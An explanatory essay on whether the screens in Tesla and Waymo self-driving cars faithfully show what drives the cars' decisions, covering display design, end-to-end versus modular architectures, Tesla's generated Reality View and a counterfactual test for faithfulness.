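# Does a self-driving car's screen show what drives its decisions?

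## What does the screen show, and what would make it faithful?

A car that drives itself, or that does most of the driving while a person watches, usually shows a simplified picture of its surroundings on a screen in the cabin. This display includes other vehicles, people on foot, lane lines, traffic signals, and a coloured line for the car's planned path. Many people take it to show what the car sees and acts on, and the companies have encouraged them. When Tesla enlarged its display in 2021, its chief executive Elon Musk called the new view "mind of car", and Nedelea (2021), in *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New 'Mind Of Car' Feature*, told readers that it let them see what the vehicle "sees". Waymo (2021), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described its passenger screens as sharing what its driving system "is thinking and seeing". But a display can show accurately what is on the road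 and still give the wrong reason for the car's braking.

### The driver's screen and the passenger's screen

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to private owners. The car steers, brakes and changes lanes all the way to a destination, but the driver is still responsible. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, the driver must "be ready to take over at all times", and a cabin camera monitors whether they are paying attention. The touchscreen shows the roadway and the objects the car has detected, such as vehicles, pedestrians, curbs and bicycles. It highlights some of these objects, which Tesla describes as "priorities" that the system "is actively controlling for". A Tesla support page with the same title as the manual chapter tells drivers to look for a blue line that represents the driving path.

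In November 2026 Tesla began giving early-access users a more elaborate display, called Reality View, with version 15 of the software. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a street scene that the car generates as it drives, with a floating arrow for the roundabout exit it will take and an indication of where it plans to turn or park.

A Waymo taxi has no human driver, so its screen is for passengers, who want to know that the ride is going well. Ryan Powell, then head of Waymo's research and design for riders, explained the screen's design in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. The car's path is green, buildings are dim, and other vehicles are flat blue rectangles. Pedestrians and cyclists get more detail because riders liked seeing arms and legs move. The screen draws them with actual points from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance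 with laser pulses. Waymo tried the same for vehicles but gave it up. Lidar picks up only the sides of a vehicle that face the sensor, so the cars on screen looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would start to doubt the technology.

The blue rectangle may well be the better picture of the road, since the parked car does have a far side. But Waymo chose it for its effect on the rider, and it is one step further from the sensor data. Passengers can also manage with much less information. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) presents a three-screen cabin with a Calm Mode, which dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information.

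Both companies also use the screen to give reasons. Tesla does this with highlighting. When a Waymo taxi has stopped for longer than usual, the screen shows the text "yielding to pedestrians", which Waymo (2019) presented as telling riders what the car is doing "and why it's stopped". Saying why the car stopped is a claim about cause, and it needs a different kind of evidence from a claim that there are pedestrians in the crosswalk.

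### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car's picture of its surroundings starts with its sensors. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that cameras collect whatever light reaches them, while lidar sends out laser pulses, radar sends out radio waves, and both measure what bounces back. Waymo's cars carry all three kinds of sensor. Tesla's robotaxis rely on eight cameras.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving sequence. Perception uses sensor data to estimate which objects are around the car, where they are, and how fast they are moving. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and a control layer converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

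In a modular system, engineers build these parts separately, and each part's output is something a person could read. For example, the perception part's list might include "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, at the right-hand kerb, standing still". An end-to-end model is a neural network, or a chain of them, that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into driving actions. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers slightly, again and again, until the output is close to what the engineers want, such as what human drivers did in recorded traffic. Between the camera image and the driving action, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called features, which later parts of the network use as input.

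No programmer decides what each feature stands for. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests, based on a Waymo research paper, that some of the numbers attached to an object would indicate whether it is a fire truck, a stop sign or a tree trunk, and others might record the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the same publication that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer", which is the argument for letting training choose the numbers.

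The two designs overlap more than their names suggest. Guan, Liu and colleagues survey the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) and find that many end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate results. These systems are end-to-end because training shapes those results around the final driving task. Waymo works this way. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception network that produces both readable objects and learned features, and is trained together with the network that generates the car's trajectory. It also describes a separate layer that checks the trajectory afterwards. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla went further towards a single network in 2024, when version 12 of FSD replaced the hand-written driving code. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI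 shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors take risks by relying on single end-to-end systems.

So a car may contain a readable list of objects that its planner doesn't depend on. Even in a modular car, where the planner uses the same list that the screen displays, the list may have forty entries and the decision to brake may depend on only one of them.

### Accurate, complete, faithful

A display is accurate if the things it draws are on the road, roughly where it puts them. It is complete if it shows everything on the road that matters for driving. Anyone in the car can check both, at least roughly, by looking out of the window. A display is faithful if it matches what influenced the car's decision, which no one can check by looking outside.

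The term "faithful" comes from research on explaining AI systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They warn that researchers often confuse the two. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that an explanation can be objectively correct about the task and still be unfaithful, if the model reached the same answer in a different way. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb is a good reason to slow down, but the car may have slowed for a different reason.

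"The way the model reached its output" is vague, but for a car it can be stated as a claim about cause. To test whether an object mattered to a plan, one can remove it from the planner's input, leave everything else unchanged, and run the planner again. The object mattered if the new plan differs from the original by more than a margin fixed beforehand, such as a half-second delay in braking. The display is faithful if the objects it presents as mattering are exactly those that did. It is unfaithful if it wrongly presents an object as mattering or leaves out one that did.

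Highlighting an object on the screen presents it as mattering to the car's decision, and so does a message like "yielding to pedestrians". Simply drawing the object does not. If a screen showed every object in the same grey, it would present none of them as mattering, although a watcher might still assume that some did. Tesla is fairly open that its screen may leave out reasons for a decision. Its manual warns that the visualization "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and that the system uses camera data the screen may not show.

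Removing objects one at a time can also mislead. If two objects are each enough to make the car slow down, removing either one changes nothing, and a tester would wrongly conclude that neither influenced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, and there is little reason to expect that in traffic. Testers would have to remove the objects together as well as one at a time.

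Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input. For example, a car's display could be faithful enough on motorways but not at junctions.

### A van and a pedestrian

In this invented example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street. A van stands at the right-hand kerb, with a pedestrian beside its front bumper. The car slows to 25 km/h as it passes them. The screen shows the van in grey and highlights the pedestrian.

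Suppose first that the pedestrian caused the slowing, so the planner would have kept the car at 40 if the pedestrian had not been in its input. The display is then accurate, complete and faithful.

Now suppose the van caused the car to slow. The planner slows for the narrow gap, and would have dropped to 25 even with nobody on the street. If the pedestrian had been there without the van, the car would have stayed at 40. The display is still accurate and complete, because it shows both objects in their places and leaves nothing out. But it is unfaithful, because it presents the pedestrian as a reason for slowing and the van as background. A network might learn to plan this way from recordings in which people slowed beside parked vans whether or not anyone was in view.

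Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, but the screen shows only a van. The display is accurate because the van is real, but it is incomplete, and it is unfaithful because it leaves out the reason the car slowed. A driver who sees the pedestrian through the windscreen but not on the screen will probably conclude that the car has not detected them, and may take the wheel unnecessarily.

In the last case, the screen draws a pedestrian where there is only a reflection in the van's window, so the display is inaccurate. Whether it is also unfaithful depends on what slowed the car. If the planner braked for the nonexistent pedestrian, the highlighted figure is faithful, and it is useful because it shows the driver why the car braked. If the car slowed for the van, the display is both inaccurate and unfaithful.

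An attentive driver has some chance of catching the phantom or the missing pedestrian, since in both cases the screen disagrees with the street. But the driver can't tell whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or for the van, because the street, the picture, and the amount and timing of the slowing are the same in both drives. The drives differ only in what the car would have done without the pedestrian, which the driver never sees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

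Drivers still attribute causes to what the car does. Nedelea reports that Sawyer Merritt, who tried version 15 on a drive of about 25 minutes, said the car braked in a parking lot for someone running across its path before he had seen them himself. Merritt was very likely right, but his evidence was only that the runner and the braking came close together in time. A driver on the street with the van would have had the same kind of evidence. Long experience helps a little, since drivers eventually meet vans without pedestrians and pedestrians without vans. But those encounters also differ in other ways, and Tesla changes the software over the air, so what a driver learned last month may be about a system the car no longer runs.

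### Why a supervisor needs the right reason

Someone supervising FSD has to keep predicting what the car will do, because they must decide whether to step in before it makes a mistake. In Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, the screen helps by communicating the next manoeuvre before it happens, so that the supervisor can "anticipate actions rather than react to surprises". Tesla, by contrast, warns drivers in its manual that they should "NEVER" make assumptions about when and where the system will stop or continue at an intersection. This is sound advice on caution, but a driver who predicted nothing could only react, and would often do so too late.

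A driver can use the path line to predict where the car will go in the next few seconds, and can soon check that prediction by seeing, for example, whether the car takes the roundabout exit. The driver can use the highlighted objects to understand what the car responds to, and so predict what it will do when the scene changes.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their measure on this second kind of prediction. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. They tested 18 language models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models, acting as observers, were given one model's answer and predicted that model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the observers'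 errors, but in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, an explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. These percentages come from text models, so they don't carry over to a car's display, but a convincing wrong explanation can also lead a driver to mispredict what the car will do.

In the earlier drive, the car slowed because of the van, but the screen highlighted the pedestrian, so the driver now believes that this car slows for people at the kerb. On the next street, a pedestrian is about to step out and there is no van. The driver expects the car to slow and waits a moment for it to do so. At 40 km/h, the car travels eleven metres for each second the driver waits.

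## Where does the picture branch off from the computation that drives the car?

A driver who uses the screen to work out what the car responds to relies on a connection between the software that produces the picture and the software that chooses the path and speed. Both start from the same sensors, but how much they share after that depends on the design. There are four basic arrangements, and in each one the driver can infer something different about the car's plan from seeing a pedestrian on the screen.

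### One object list for the screen and the planner

In a modular system, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects. One copy of the list goes through prediction software to the planner, whose output controls steering and braking. Another copy goes to graphics software, which draws the objects on the screen. On the street with the van, the planner and the graphics software would get the same two entries, the van and the pedestrian.

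When the screen and the planner use the same list of objects, any pedestrian shown on the screen was also among the planner's inputs. None of the other designs guarantees as strong a link between picture and plan. Engineers can also delete the pedestrian from the list and see whether the plan changes. But the list doesn't show which objects affected the plan, and drawing it introduces differences between the picture and the planner's inputs.

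The screen and the planner can use different confidence thresholds. Perception software usually gives each detection a score for how likely it is to be real. Suppose the planner slows the car for anything above 30 percent, while the screen draws only objects above 60 percent so that doubtful shapes don't flicker in and out. A shape that scores 45 percent will slow the car without appearing on the screen. Designers may also smooth the drawn positions by averaging them over several frames, which can hide the sudden jump that made the planner brake.

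Drawing the picture also takes time. If the picture is half a second old and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, a stopped lorry appears almost 14 metres farther away than it is. Guan and colleagues point out that planners in modular systems may work from "delayed or discretized abstractions", so the planner's own list can be out of date too.

Graphics software usually has a fixed library of 3D models, so it draws each object as the closest matching model. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, Not Tesla App's guide to the company's older displays, explains that Tesla draws the most common vehicle types and will need to add more as it expands to other countries. The guide also reports that the cars' data already identified other Teslas by model when Musk was still only planning to have the display draw them that way.

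Designers leave some objects out so that the picture stays readable. The planner may still steer slightly wider around a row of bins that the screen doesn't show. It may also use inputs that have no obvious picture, such as the route, the car's own speed, or a mapped bend beyond the top of a hill.

### A planner that uses drawable entries

Object lists lose information. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that object detection typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the surrounding context that could help later parts of the system. Chained end-to-end models pass on features instead. A well-known example is UniAD, a research system designed to link perception, prediction and planning in one network (Hu, Yang and colleagues, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, 2023).

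UniAD first turns images from several cameras into a grid of features, laid out like a map. A tracking module then keeps a set of numbers, called a query, for each road user. It fills in each query using attention, which mixes in information from the grid and gives some parts more weight than others. Another module makes similar queries for lanes, dividers and crossings. A motion module combines information across these queries and forecasts several possible paths for each road user. One extra query represents the car itself and takes in information from the others in the same way.

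The planner starts from the car's own entry and combines it with a command to turn left, turn right or keep going. It then attends to the overhead grid again and produces a series of future positions for the car. Finally, the system adjusts this path to avoid collisions. Another module has predicted which grid cells other road users will occupy at each moment, and the system looks for the path τ with the lowest value of

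λ_coord · ‖τ − τ̂‖₂ + λ_obs · Σ_t D(τ_t, Ô_t)

τ̂ is the path the planner first proposed, and Ô_t is the predicted map of occupied cells at time t. The term with τ̂ keeps the new path close to the proposed one. D is a penalty for being near occupied cells. Each occupied cell within a set distance of the car's planned position adds an amount that follows a bell curve, highest when the car is right on top of the cell. The two λ values set the balance between staying close to the proposed path and avoiding obstacles.

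A screen could draw boxes from the tracking entries and lane lines from the map entries. The design would then guarantee that the entry behind a drawn pedestrian is also available to the car's own entry, which feeds into the steering, but not that it gets any weight there. The planner also attends to the overhead grid directly, without going through the entries, so it could swerve for a puddle that no module represents as an object. A screen that drew only the entries would show an empty lane.

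The picture and the driving computation are more closely linked in the collision adjustment. UniAD predicts occupied cells separately for each road user before merging them, so a tester could leave one van out of the merged map and run the adjustment again. If the path changes, the van's predicted position helped shape it. But the van may already have influenced the proposed path before this step, and the test wouldn't show that.

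### Objects drawn alongside the plan

The picture can also branch off after a shared encoder, a network that processes the camera images and sends the resulting features to several separate outputs, called heads. One head uses the features to plan the driving. An auxiliary head turns the same features into object boxes, which appear on the screen but don't go to the planner.

Hu and colleagues noted that a shared encoder saves computation on the car's chips and makes it easy to add tasks, although training on one task can make the network worse at another. They listed Tesla, Mobileye and Nvidia among the companies with designs of this general type. PARA-Drive, a later research system, also runs its modules in parallel.

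When the auxiliary head draws a pedestrian, the features must contain enough information to locate one. The planner receives the same features but may not use that information. It may have learned to slow for the van, while the auxiliary head, trained on labelled pedestrians, draws the pedestrian accurately.

The deletion test also stops working, because the planner never reads the pedestrian's box. If a tester deletes the box and runs the planner again, the plan will stay the same even if the car slowed for the pedestrian. The tester would have to change the features or the camera image instead.

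### A separate network for the picture

In the most loosely connected design, one network uses camera images to drive the car and another uses them to draw the picture. This guarantees only that both networks use the same cameras, and either may miss something the other detects. If the driving network misses a cyclist that the picture network draws, the screen reassures the driver when they need to take over.

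A convincing picture is not evidence of a closer link to the computation that drives the car. Ashok Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's vice-president of AI, showed a network that generates video for all eight of a car's cameras at once in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for a workshop at the ICCV computer-vision conference. He pointed out that even the wheel rims of other vehicles stay consistent from one camera to the next, in clips of a minute or more. Tesla uses this network as a simulator for testing its driving software. The simulator responds to driving actions but doesn't choose them, so it can produce a detailed and coherent street without containing any reason for the car's behaviour.

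Designers can tie the picture more closely to the plan by feeding the driving network's objects or planned path into the network that makes the picture. Tesla's Reality View generates its street scene, so how closely that scene follows the plan depends partly on how much Tesla does this.

A single screen can also mix sources. If the path line comes straight from the planner, it accurately shows where the car plans to go, even if the surrounding objects come from an auxiliary head and the buildings come from a map.

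### Tesla's screens before version 15

In October 2020, Tesla released a beta version of FSD with a new visualization to a small number of customers. A hacker called GreenTheOnly then got into the software's developer mode and found a much more detailed "augmented reality" view. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving’s cool augmented reality view previewed by noted hacker* concluded that customers were seeing only a fraction of what the car processed. In 2021, Tesla followed with a view that Musk called "mind of car". The release notes that Nedelea quoted described only an expanded visualization with "additional surrounding information", though Musk's name for it suggested a look at the car's reasoning.

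Tesla draws these pictures with a game engine, the software that video-game developers use to render 3D scenes. In 2025, according to Carscoops, GreenTheOnly found that the existing visualization ran on the Godot engine and that Tesla was adding an Unreal Engine version for some Model S and Model X cars. In *AMD-Powered Tesla Model S And X EVs Are Getting Unreal Engine Upgrades*, HotHardware expected a massive improvement in the graphics. A new engine can make the lorry on the screen look more realistic without adding to the car's data about the real lorry.

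A bug in 2022 showed that the graphics can fail while the driving continues. After the update to FSD Beta version 10.69.2, drivers saw the picture repeatedly fall out of sync with live driving data, and one saw the camera images become pixelated. Teslascope, a service that tracks Tesla's software, said the bug did not affect driving performance, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta users report visualization bug in v10.69.2*.

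While the bug lasted, the screen showed drivers a street their car had already moved through. If Teslascope was right, the driving software didn't depend on the graphics. The planner and the screen could still have used the same information, since the bug could occur even if both used one object list.

Version 12 changed the relation between the picture and the driving more deeply. Musk demonstrated it in a live broadcast from a Model S in August 2023 (Kothari 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). When it reached early customers, Chen, in *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, quoted the description of it as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". Cars and lane lines still appeared on the screen, but Elluswamy said that the network driving the car "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries,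 although engineers can train it to output them as "auxiliary things".

Before version 12, a car drawn on the screen probably corresponded to something the planner's code used. From version 12 through version 14, the drawn car may have come from an auxiliary head on the driving network, or from a separate perception network that Tesla kept running for the display. Elluswamy didn't say which one supplies the customer's screen.

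### What the owner's manual promises

In the Model S manual, Tesla describes highlighted objects as the priorities that the system is "actively controlling for". Just below, Tesla warns that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of objects, road markings and signals. Both statements have the same wording in copies of the manual from April 2025, June 2026 and August 2026.

In the note, Tesla warns that the screen may not show everything. In the sentence about highlighting, it says that highlighted objects matter to the car's decisions, but it doesn't rule out that other objects matter too. The two statements are therefore compatible, and together they imply that the car may be responding to something shown in grey or to something that isn't on the screen.

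On the street with the van, the car slowed for the van, but the screen highlighted the pedestrian. Tesla's warning covers the missing highlight on the van but not the highlight on the pedestrian, which would contradict the manual.

"Actively controlling for" could mean that the object is changing the car's path or speed at that moment, or only that the system is tracking the object in case it moves. Elsewhere in the manual, Tesla says that when traffic ahead slows, the system shows blue arrows in the lane and slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. A driver who sees the arrows will naturally assume the car is slowing because of that vehicle.

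A hand-written planner makes it fairly easy to find out which objects to highlight. The code might calculate a safe speed for each object and choose the lowest, so the object that requires that speed is the reason for slowing. An end-to-end network has no such step, so some other component has to work out which objects are priorities. Tesla was already using the sentence about highlighting in April 2025, well after version 12 replaced the hand-written driving code, but it doesn't explain in the manual how the system selects the objects. In the August 2026 copy, Tesla also warns that the system's behaviour "may appear inconsistent" to a driver, which gives the driver more reason to look to the screen for an explanation.

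### How Waymo chooses what riders see

Waymo's designers began by riding in cars with human drivers. In a talk that the Institute of Design published as *Bonus* (2025), Ryan Powell describes a passenger who feels the car slow, looks up, sees the driver watching a jogger, and goes back to their phone. Waymo wanted its screen to replace that glance at the driver. Unlike the driver's gaze, which is part of driving, the screen shows what a design team has decided to draw.

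Waymo's engineers use internal tools that Powell says are for people who want to understand everything the car can see "and what's affecting its behavior". He considered this far too complex for riders, whose screen shows only a selection. At first the selection didn't include traffic cones, and riders were anxious in construction zones because they couldn't tell whether the car understood the layout. The car could already recognise cones, so a rider who concluded from the screen that it couldn't see them would have been wrong. The designers only had to turn the cones on in the display.

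Riders also asked why the buildings outside the window were missing from the screen, so Waymo added building shapes, which come from Google Maps and not the car's sensors. Other parts of the display show why the car is waiting or slowing. When the car waits for someone at a crosswalk, the screen highlights that crosswalk because, Powell says, "that is what we are yielding to". A text message can also name a cyclist as the reason for slowing. Powell doesn't explain which part of the software supplies these reasons.

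Waymo's newer Ojai taxis also have a voice assistant, which uses Google's Gemini model. According to Waymo, it can answer questions about the journey or the neighbourhood, but it works independently of the driving system and "does not have access to real-time driving data". If a rider asks why the car has just braked, the assistant can't check the computation that made it brake.

### Waymo's readable objects

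A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows both readable objects and embeddings, another word for features, going into the decoder that produces driving actions. Waymo's system is therefore more like UniAD than like a network that draws objects only in parallel with the driving computation. But the decoder could rely mainly on the embeddings, and neither Tsui nor Waymo reports how much the driving depends on each.

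The decoder also receives signals from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be clear, but the model's signals can lead the car to turn around or take a different route. If the screen showed only boxes and lanes, a passenger would not see why the car turned away from an open road.

Waymo's main argument for readable objects is that they make the system easier to check. Its software can use them to test whether a plan is correct and safe as the car drives, to run large simulations efficiently, and to score the system's driving during training. Engineers can also test perception separately by checking whether the network has found everything they know is in a scene, as Understanding AI explains.

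Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end networks, where it is hard to understand how the system reaches its decisions. Waymo addresses this with its separate checking layer, a safety system that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

This is a strong argument for safety but a weaker one for faithfulness. The safety system can reject a path that would hit a pedestrian without any information about why the main network proposed it. It also adds another possible cause of the car's behavior. If it blocks a turn, a faithful message to the rider would have to include the rule it enforced, which the main network's plan wouldn't contain.

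### Tesla's case against an object list

In his October 2025 talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla had once preferred a modular design because it was "so much easier to debug". But he argued that the connection between perception and planning can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception results were, and that engineers struggle to express good driving in code. In one of his videos, a Tesla crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to decide in advance how bad driving through a puddle is compared with entering that lane.

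In other clips, the car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, but reverses and drives around geese that are standing still. Neither a list of boxes labelled "animal" nor a screen that drew those boxes would capture the difference.

Another video shows a car ahead spinning out, hitting a barrier and bouncing back. The Tesla was braking at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car reached the barrier. Elluswamy takes this as evidence that the network anticipated the rebound. The timing rules out a system that brakes only after the impact, but a network that brakes hard for any car at a strange angle would also have braked this early.

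Elluswamy also addressed the objection that nobody can debug such a network. He said engineers can prompt the same model for other outputs, including objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, 3D maps of occupied space, and explanations in plain language. The model can also reconstruct the street through Gaussian splatting, which represents a 3D scene as many soft, coloured blobs. If the car speeds up or slows down, engineers can look at the reconstruction to see whether the car is safely avoiding an obstacle. In his view, these outputs help people interpret the model's understanding and "sort of" give some guarantees about safety.

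If the model can draw an obstacle, information about the obstacle can be decoded from it, but the driving may still depend on something else. Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the car and that "everything else is auxiliary", though he added that the auxiliary outputs can help the model predict the right actions. That is a reason to expect some overlap between what the model can draw and what it uses to drive, but it doesn't show which objects affected any particular decision.

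He also acknowledged that a driving network can learn the wrong thing. Thirty seconds of video from all the cameras, together with the route and the car's speed, can come to about two billion tokens, the units of data that the network processes. The network has to reduce these to roughly two tokens for the next steering and acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn "spurious correlations", patterns that happen to accompany the right action in the training data but aren't the reason for it.

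Tesla tries to prevent this by selecting varied and unusual examples from its fleet's driving. For the van and the pedestrian, it would need recordings of people driving past vans with no pedestrian nearby, and past pedestrians with no van nearby. With too few of these, the network can learn to slow for the van while its auxiliary outputs show the pedestrian in the right place.

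## Does Tesla's Reality View show what drives the car?

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to its first American customers on 21 November 2026, and much of the excitement online was about the screen. The older display placed plain grey 3D models around the car, while Reality View looks like footage from a camera flying just behind the roof. *四大工程秘密* ("four engineering secrets"), an account by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, notes that even the coloured lights on roadside trees appear. One owner was amazed to see ocean waves, according to *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026), an enthusiastic piece from the Chinese AI outlet 新智元. When the car backs out of a parking space, the view swings round to the front by itself, then returns to the rear once the car drives forward.

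Musk replied on X that AI was generating the video in real time, without a game engine, after many viewers guessed that Tesla had put Unreal in the car. A neural network produces the scenery pixel by pixel, so the picture doesn't come with a list of objects to compare with what the planner used.

### One encoder, two networks

Musk explained the design in further posts, which *不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (陳, 2026) summarises. A shared encoder, which Tesla calls the Universal Vision Encoder, turns camera video and data on the car's own motion into a new set of features 18 times a second. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) uses these features to output the steering, acceleration and braking. On a side path, a second network with about 1 billion parameters uses the same features to generate the street on the screen.

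In simplified form, with E for the encoder, D for the driving model and G for the picture generator:

features = E(camera video, car's motion)

driving action = D(features, route)

picture = G(features, previous picture, noise)

The second line includes the route because Elluswamy listed it among the driving network's inputs in his 2025 talk. According to Musk, the driving model never receives the picture, and the generator works from the encoder's features, not from the driving model's decision.

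新智元 paraphrases Elluswamy as making the stronger claim that the same end-to-end model both drives the car and draws the scene. This is true only if "the model" includes the encoder, because the branch that draws the scene splits off before the 3-billion-parameter part that chooses the steering and braking.

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla's release notes describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". In the notes, Tesla credits the new encoder with a 25-fold improvement in how often a human has to make a critical intervention, but it hasn't published the underlying rate. Even if the figure is right, it is evidence about how useful the encoder's features are for driving and doesn't show whether the picture is good.

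### How the car generates each picture

The generator is a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise from them. During training, engineers take a clean picture x and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The picture is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network learns the direction from the noisy version back towards the clean one. Ordinary diffusion models take dozens of small steps and recompute the direction at each one, which is too slow for a moving car.

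Musk said that Tesla uses a "conditional mean-flow" model. 钛媒体 traces the idea to MeanFlow, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT published in May 2025. A mean-flow network learns the average direction over a whole stretch of the path, written u, and can then cover that stretch in one jump:

z_r = z_t − (t − r)·u(z_t, r, t)

Setting r to 0 gives a finished picture in a single step. "Conditional" means the network also receives the encoder's features, so removing the noise produces a picture of this particular street.

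A Tesla adds some noise to the last picture it generated and gives the result to the generator along with the newest features. The generator removes the noise and produces eight new frames. Starting from the old picture instead of pure noise makes the job easier and keeps the video from flickering, since two pictures drawn from scratch might place the same tree slightly differently.

More noise gives the newest features more influence but makes the video less steady. With little noise, most of the old picture survives, and a pedestrian who has just appeared must replace pavement that the generator has already drawn.

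### How old is the picture?

Each batch of eight frames takes four encoder cycles to generate, which is 222 milliseconds at 18 cycles a second. The screen plays 36 frames a second, so each batch also lasts 222 milliseconds, and the next is ready just as the previous one runs out. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 6.7 metres in that time.

The delay between something happening on the street and the driver seeing it on the screen is longer than this interval, because the cameras and the encoder also need time and an event may have to wait for the next batch. The two are easy to confuse, and the blogger 常青-CQ (2026), in *元戎推出reality view 特斯拉延迟0.22秒马斯克称可再降35%*, gave Tesla's delay as about 0.22 seconds. Suppose each batch uses only the features available when it starts. A child who steps out just after that will miss the current batch and appear in the next one, almost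 444 milliseconds after stepping out, before counting the other delays. The generator might compensate for steady motion by drawing a moving car slightly ahead of where the features put it, but it can't do that for a child it has no information about.

Musk acknowledged that the delay is high and blamed limited computing power. The car's computer has six neural network accelerators, and generating the picture uses half of one. The accelerators mostly handle 8-bit whole numbers, so softmax, a standard neural network operation, takes 28 emulated steps. Musk expects to cut the delay by about 35 percent by feeding newer features into the generator's later layers while it is still working on a batch. The new delay can't be calculated by taking 35 percent off 222 milliseconds, because that figure covers only part of the current delay.

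The driving model receives new features from the encoder every 56 milliseconds and can use them before the picture updates. The car can therefore start braking for a child a fraction of a second before the child can appear on the screen.

### The case for trusting the picture

Tesla's older displays could draw only what was in their library of 3D models. 新智元 describes a night drive in which the wind had blown a huge branch across the lane. Reality View drew the branch. The car backed up to make room to turn, then drove around the branch over the grass on the left. With the old display, the driver might have seen an empty lane on the screen while the car reversed for no apparent reason.

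The shared encoder also removes one way the picture and the driving could disagree. If the encoder misses a cyclist, neither gets that information, whereas with two entirely separate networks, one could detect the cyclist while the other didn't. A generator couldn't have guessed that a branch would be lying in that lane. Drawing something so unexpected in the right place is good evidence that the information was in the features, and so was available to the driving model.

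钛媒体 goes further, concluding that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are what the driving model has recognised at that moment. 陳 does too, telling owners that the picture comes from the self-driving system's understanding of its surroundings.

### Same features, different uses

That conclusion doesn't follow from the design, because the generator, like an auxiliary head, could draw the van and the pedestrian perfectly from the driving model's features even if the driving model uses those features only to slow for the van.

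The picture's detail is a reason to doubt that it shows what drives the car. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in Optimus, its humanoid robot, so the features probably contain much that is irrelevant to driving. The lights on the trees are one example. If the generator can draw lights that are irrelevant to driving, its drawing of a pedestrian doesn't by itself show that the driving model is using the pedestrian.

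The driving model can also respond to something the screen doesn't show. Suppose the features contain a faint sign of ice on the road. The driving model may have learned to slow for it, while the generator draws ordinary wet tarmac because ice and wet tarmac look almost the same. The driver would see the car slow down while the screen showed no ice.

A realistic street scene doesn't show why the car slows unless Tesla marks some objects as priorities, as its earlier displays did.

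### What the generator learns to draw

The generator's output depends on what its training rewarded. According to 钛媒体, Tesla distilled the generator from the much larger model that it uses as a simulator in its data centres, which means it trained the small network to reproduce the large one's output. Musk described the larger model as a "~pixel-perfect world model" that Tesla relies on for synthetic training data.

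Training of this kind scores a picture by how closely it resembles another picture. The score improves when the generator puts the van in the right place, so training pushes the display towards accuracy. But the score doesn't include the driving model's decision, so a perfect picture of the street would score the same whether the car had slowed for the van, the pedestrian or neither.

*From Feed-Forward to Flow* (Chen, 2026) compares two ways of building a view of a scene from images. When the features leave something uncertain, networks that reconstruct the scene directly tend to average the possibilities into a blur, while networks that generate it invent sharp details that are plausible but don't match the scene. The generated details matched better when the networks had closer views to work from.

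For example, suppose the features suggest a 30 percent chance that someone is standing behind the van, and a cautious driving model slows down a little. An averaged picture would show a faint person, which would at least let the driver see that there was uncertainty. But realistic street scenes don't contain see-through people, so a generator that had learned the odds well would draw a solid person about three times in ten and an empty pavement the rest of the time. The driver would see either the car slowing for no visible reason or a definite pedestrian where the features suggest only a 30 percent chance of one.

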